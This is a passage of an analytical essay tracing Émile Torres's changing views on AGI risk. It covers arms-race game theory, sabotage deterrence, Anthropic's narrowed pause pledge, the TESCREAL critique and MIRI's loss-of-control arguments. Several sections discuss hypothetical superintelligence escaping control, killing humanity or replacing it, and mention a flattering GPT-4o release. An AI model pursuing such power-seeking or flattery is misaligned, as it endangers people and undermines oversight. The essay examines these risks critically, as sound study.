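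The first danger is war. If ASI would put China at America's mercy, China has a reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project of that size would be hard to hide, and America would lose its lead if spies could steal the research. The second is loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in the system's ability, which leaves little time to learn to control it, and a system that can defeat every army is the worst kind to lose control of. Even if the project avoids both dangers, the few people who command the ASI could overpower their own country's institutions.

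Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by copying the other, much as in the middle range of the two-state example. In their illustration, on the reading that fits their explanation, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to hold back too. If each state gets only 3 when both hold back, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. The amount of trust a state needs therefore depends heavily on how bad its leaders think a race would be.

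They also give a case in which a state races anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, building is the lesser risk. An agreement that reduced the 20 per cent to below 10 would reverse the choice, provided each side could check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are feasible because an ASI project would look very different from civilian AI. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about controlling AI in general. Its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look closely at a country's commercial and military secrets.

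In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, a rival can sabotage the project by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing a data centre. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think that it already exists. Torres had doubted that mutually assured destruction could restrain a race to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the problem by deterring states before they build a system they could lose control of.

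Hendrycks and colleagues see the threat of sabotage as a source of stability, but Katzke and Futerman expect it to cause a war. To keep the situation stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear rules of escalation, transparency about data centres, and building data centres far from cities. A rival would also have to recognise a dangerous project in time to sabotage it, which could be difficult if the project looks like ordinary commercial research.

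In his chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would be unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The race looks so urgent because people assume that it would. To disarm an opponent, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, in an operation with thousands of components that nobody could test beforehand. The opponent could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea's economy is minuscule beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and Fearon doesn't expect AGI to change that.

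If Fearon is right, Torres's winner-take-all scenario is unlikely and states have less reason to hurry. Leaders might still race, or strike first, if they wrongly believed that a rival was about to escape retaliation. Fearon's argument also does not address the risk of an AGI escaping control, on which he says he has no considered view. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which was also Torres's concern in the 2019 chapter on governance.

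### Companies and corner-cutting

Much of the race in 2026 is between companies, and Brundage argues that competition already makes them cut corners. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, whereas they now typically describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks. Better procedures might explain part of the change, but he reasons that companies should then be catching more faults before release, and they keep missing obvious ones. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

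Brundage also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if others did. Such a clause may be sensible for each company, but it can let safeguards fall to the level of the least careful one, and it does nothing to raise them again.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it stopped promising to pause development unilaterally. Its original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which removed that promise, took effect on 24 February and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more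 transparent and accountable.

Anthropic's main argument for narrowing its safety pledge was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless.

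This is good evidence for Torres's claim that a race compromises precautions, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. How much protection was lost is less clear. A promise to pause has an effect only when a company would otherwise have continued, and the new policy also provides for regular risk reports with outside review. Anthropic's argument may be correct for a single company. If so, the situation would be a real case of the trap in the two-state example.

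Kreps thinks developing AGI faster could make states safer, because the most dangerous time is the period before it arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick arrival would shorten it, and AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. She worries about faulty forecasts but says little about losing control of the AGI, the danger that matters most for Torres's conclusion.

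Kreps's argument also assumes that competitors can see roughly how far along the others are, and she admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Companies are also tempted to hide their progress. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

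## How Torres's position changed from 2020 to 2026

When Torres warned against a race to AGI in 2019, they still belonged to the movement they now blame for starting one. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter article from 2 November, they say they were a member from 2009 to 2019. They call the movement TESCREAL, after seven overlapping ideologies with followers in Silicon Valley.

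In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), Torres recalls discovering Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* around 2006 and disliking its ideas at first. Kurzweil predicted a period of technological change so fast that it would irreversibly transform human life. In an earlier book, he had given a planet in Earth's position a "better than even chance" of getting through it. Torres found those odds outrageous and thought that perhaps nobody should develop the technologies. But the book gradually convinced them that nothing could stop science and technology, and they came to embrace the future they had feared.

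Torres now rejects the belief that ASI is inevitable. That belief probably explains much of their earlier arguments, since anyone who holds it can only hope that ASI's builders solve the control problem first. Rejecting it leaves people the option of refusing to build ASI, and gives them more reason to ask why anyone wants it.

In 2021 Torres attacked longtermism in essays for Current Affairs and Aeon. Torres mainly objected that if trillions of possible future people count as much as living ones, almost any suffering today can look negligible, and extreme measures to protect the future can look justified. Defenders of longtermism reply that they need not follow every argument to its extreme conclusion, and that concern for the far future can make a present problem such as climate change more important.

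### The warnings continue

Torres rejected longtermism but still argued, in a 2022 article for The Washington Post, that an ASI could cause human extinction. In Torres's example, programmers tell an ASI to establish world peace, and it launches every nuclear weapon on the planet because there can be no war without people. Tangermann summarised the article for the website Futurism under the headline *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, which is too strong, since Torres argued only that extinction was possible.

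This example has the same weakness as the self-driving car example from 2017. A machine able to break into the world's missile systems would presumably understand that people who ask for peace want to stay alive. Torres's next point is better. Programmers could forbid the nuclear plan, but they would still have to worry about the machine's "Plan B", and no list of prohibitions can cover plans nobody has thought of.

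Torres's remedy had changed more than their account of the danger. In 2019 they wanted competitors to cooperate and take care. Now they wrote that AI research "must slow down, or even pause", and that governments should compel researchers who would not do so voluntarily. They still thought ASI might help cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

In May 2023 many prominent researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Torres would probably have agreed with it in 2019. But HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) quotes Torres as objecting that elites care about extinction because it would affect them too, whereas lesser harms to marginalised people attract no such signatures. On this view, marginalised groups lose if AGI kills everyone,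 but they also lose if the money goes to preventing hypothetical disasters, because the powerful continue to ignore them.

This objection is about attention and doesn't bear on how likely extinction is. It also assumes that the two concerns compete. They may compete for research money, but a law requiring companies to test their systems before release could help with both.

A month later, Torres's Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* attributed to "AI doomers" the claim that a misaligned AGI would kill everyone, not out of hatred but because human bodies contain useful atoms. ("AI doomerism" is a critical label for the view that building ASI would probably kill everyone.) Torres had made nearly the same point six years earlier with the ant colony example. By August 2023, Torres thought that "godlike" AI would probably neither kill everyone nor unlock the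 secrets of the universe, and compared these hopes and fears to early ones about radioactivity.

### The TESCREAL critique

Torres coined the acronym with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. It stands for:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with indefinitely long lives or new senses;
- extropianism, an optimistic and libertarian form of transhumanism;
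- singularitarianism, the expectation that a technological Singularity is coming and the wish to help it along;
- cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to spreading intelligence through the universe;
- rationalism, here an internet community devoted to better reasoning and much concerned with AI;
- effective altruism, the attempt to work out how to do the most good;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres set out the critique in the journal First Monday in 2024, arguing that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps AGI's builders avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups. They urged researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures.

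That advice is sensible whether or not the history is right, because it is very difficult to test a machine that is supposed to do everything. The history also can't tell us whether AGI is dangerous. Whether Bostrom's claim about instrumental convergence is true doesn't depend on who influenced him. The history is more relevant to what the builders want, which Torres increasingly wrote about.

In the Asterisk essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, although an effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. Torres has replied that they never claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a "TESCREAList", and that some effective altruists care about neither AGI nor longtermism. Sirius,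 who interviewed Torres for the magazine Mindplex and has long had links with transhumanism, also asked how many people accept the whole bundle.

Torres's reply is reasonable, but it makes the label harder to apply. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres defines TESCREAL as the "dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley" and says its central aim is to create posthumans who will colonise the universe. Someone who only fears misaligned AI does not hold that view, so Torres needs separate evidence for each person they include. Torres cites a New York Times profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that described his involvement in effective altruism and rationalism and Kurzweil's influence on him. This shows where some of Amodei's ideas came from, but not that he accepts all seven ideologies.

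### Doubts about doom, and why extinction would be bad

By 2025 Torres described themself as "quite skeptical" of the doomer stance. They sketched an ASI that thinks millions of times faster than a brain and kills everyone within a week, then said they did not endorse the scenario or the arguments behind it. In 2017 they had given a similar difference in speed as one of their reasons for alarm.

For support, Torres pointed to their 2023 article, Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, a paper by Häggström examining challenges to Bostrom's account of AI goals, and a paper by Thorstad against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's paper is the most damaging to Torres's earlier position. He argued, among other things, that improvements tend to become harder to find as research goes on, whereas Torres's reply to Shermer depended on each generation of AI making the next substantially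 better. Häggström offers Torres less support, because he later defended the case for AI risk against Müller and Cannon.

Torres also gave a reason of their own. They considered the forecast *AI 2027* mostly science-fiction speculation, and warned that details make a story more believable but less likely to be true. This warning is close to the argument from a chain of "ifs" that Torres left unanswered in 2017. It works against a particular story, but much less well against the general claim that an ASI would kill everyone, because there may be many different ways for that to happen. Together they could be likely even if each one is very unlikely.

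Torres had meanwhile developed a different account of why extinction would be bad. They distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. Torres holds, with some qualifications, an equivalence view, on which nothing else about extinction is bad. People who hold a further-loss view think extinction is also bad because of what would disappear with humanity, such as future happiness, art and science.

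They illustrate the difference with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. There are about 8.3 billion people, so each percentage point is 83 million deaths. On an equivalence view, if every death counts the same, going from 99 to 100 per cent is as bad as going from 98 to 99. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who held a further-loss view, thought the last step was far worse than all the others together, because it also prevents every future generation. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. If each of those lives counts as a loss, the last percentage point means losing 500 trillion future lives as well as 83 million present ones.

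Torres allows that the last people might suffer more than the victims of any other disaster because they would know that nothing comes afterwards, but this suffering would still be part of the process of going extinct. If an ASI used good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone, without coercion, not to have children, an equivalence theorist would not object to the resulting extinction, though most longtermists would consider it a tragedy.

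Giving up the further-loss view need not weaken the 2019 warning much. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8.3 billion people means an expected 83 million deaths, which is more than enough reason to be careful. The choice of view matters more when the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance means about 8,000 expected deaths on an equivalence view, but some 500 million expected lost lives if Sagan's future people count. Without the further-loss view, Torres's old argument that even a very small probability matters when the consequences are massive is much weaker, and more depends on whether the doomers are right about how likely extinction is.

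Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, an ASI that killed and replaced every member of *Homo sapiens* would not have caused human extinction. People who agree that humanity must survive may therefore want very different outcomes.

### Success as the danger

This ambiguity is central to Torres's newsletters of autumn 2026. In 2017 they hoped that a controlled superintelligence would make the future brighter than ever. They now think biological humans will probably die out if companies build an ASI "aligned" with TESCREAL values. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres calls this "the likely outcome" in one place and almost certain in another.

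*AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) starts from Bostrom's concept of existential risk, which Torres takes to cover any event that prevents a "cosmic posthuman utopia" of digital people living in vast computer simulations. The alignment problem is how to make sure ASI does not cause an existential catastrophe. Torres therefore concludes that an aligned ASI is, by definition, one that brings the utopia about.

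That conclusion doesn't follow, because avoiding a terrible outcome doesn't guarantee a good one. An ASI that cured a disease on request and then switched itself off when told to would have avoided a catastrophe and left people free to decide what to do next. Torres has a stronger case for saying that, on Bostrom's definition, never developing the technology could itself be an existential catastrophe. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) quotes an open letter to Pinker in which Scott Alexander wrote that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn humanity to a "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

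Torres next has to show that humans would not survive alongside posthumans. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace humanity from people who want the two to coexist. Torres considers coexistence "totally implausible" because posthumans would run science, the economy and politics, while humans would be useless to them and would use resources that posthumans could put to other purposes.

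This argument repeats the ant colony analogy, with posthumans as the builders. It is awkward for someone who doubts that a misaligned ASI would kill everyone, because both predictions assume that powerful beings will clear away whatever is in their way. Thorstad's reply to the doomers, that beings that want resources may also care about other things, applies here too. A posthuman who used to be a person might well care about people, and an ASI that was aligned in the ordinary sense would have been built to care about them.

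Torres could answer that the danger comes from the builders' values and doesn't require an accident. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026), published on 3 December, cites Elon Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's company xAI, had earlier written that people should accept it if a worthy superintelligence destroyed humanity, and Musk fired him.

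Other examples are weaker. Torres quotes Amodei as saying that medical progress might make it possible to alter human biology radically, and that digital copies of minds might someday help humanity go beyond its physical limits, but Amodei also said that such copies carry risks. Torres acknowledges that Amodei would probably never say in public that biological humans should die out. Someone can want longer lives without wanting everyone else replaced.

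An aligned ASI might also be dangerous because of how people would react to it. Alexander and his co-authors describe a good future in which people willingly hand all power to virtuous ASIs. Torres argues that hardly any of the world's 8.3 billion people want this, and asks whether trying it could start a war. Torres presents this as a prediction and says they advocate only "debate and persuasion". Unlike the claim about posthumans, this argument does not require anyone to want humans gone. It resembles the 2019 worry that an AGI could serve one government's interests at everyone else's expense.

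### What safety researchers say they want

Torres calls the ultimate aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist", but only for the field "as traditionally conceived" by researchers such as Yudkowsky. The term "AI safety" now covers much more. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for defining the field as the effort to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. In the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a safety researcher describes a colleague who said that they worked on alignment and not on "that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

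The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is a fairer test because it belongs to the tradition Torres has in mind. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In a version for the forum LessWrong, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, say the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. Their key points are that AI can exceed human ability, that a superintelligence would probably pursue goals, that those goals would probably be the wrong ones, that this would be lethal, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

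None of these five points mentions posthumans or space colonisation. Someone who wants biological humans to live exactly as they do now could accept them all. MIRI's stated concern therefore differs from the one we would expect from Torres's definition of alignment.

The researchers' ultimate hopes may differ from their stated aims. Yudkowsky has written of a "glorious transhumanist future", and MIRI's Nate Soares has treated utopia as practically certain if people manage to direct an ASI towards their ideal objectives. Torres has good evidence that some of the field's founders wanted a posthuman future, but much less evidence that preventing extinction is merely a means to it, or that the many researchers who now work on getting AI systems to follow instructions share the founders' hopes.

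MIRI and Torres are closer on what to do next than their quarrel suggests. MIRI wants governments to act quickly, and Torres wants the Democrats elected to Congress in November 2026 to deal with an "out-of-control AI race". The larger disagreement is about the purpose of any delay. Alexander wants to give scientists time to solve alignment, whereas Torres doesn't want the project to succeed on its supporters' terms.

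Torres also still worries about machines that escape control. In *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (2026), Torres asks whether failures that month at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority might preview rogue AIs. Torres suspected that a new air traffic system caused the aviation failure, mainly because of its timing. Even if it did, a fault in a scheduling tool would not be an example of an AI seeking power.

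Torres's main project is now political. In *Humor and Dread* (2026), Torres announced talks with about 15 academics and activists on founding an anti-TESCREAL institute. The table gives Torres's answers to four questions at five dates.

| Year | Is ASI likely to kill everyone? | Why would extinction be bad? | What would success in alignment bring? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Yes by default, though the risk might prove over-hyped | | A future "brighter than ever before" | Solve the control problem |
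| 2019 | An uncontrolled AGI could, by default | | Possibly victory for one state, if the AGI served its interests | Solve the control problem first and avoid an arms race |
| 2022 | It could | | Perhaps cures for diseases and a cleaner environment | Slow or pause AI research |
| 2025 | "Quite skeptical" | Suffering and early deaths | | Prevent catastrophes that would cause mass suffering and death |
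| 2026 | | | Probably the end of biological humans, if the ASI had TESCREAL values | Oppose the TESCREAL project through debate, persuasion and a new institute |
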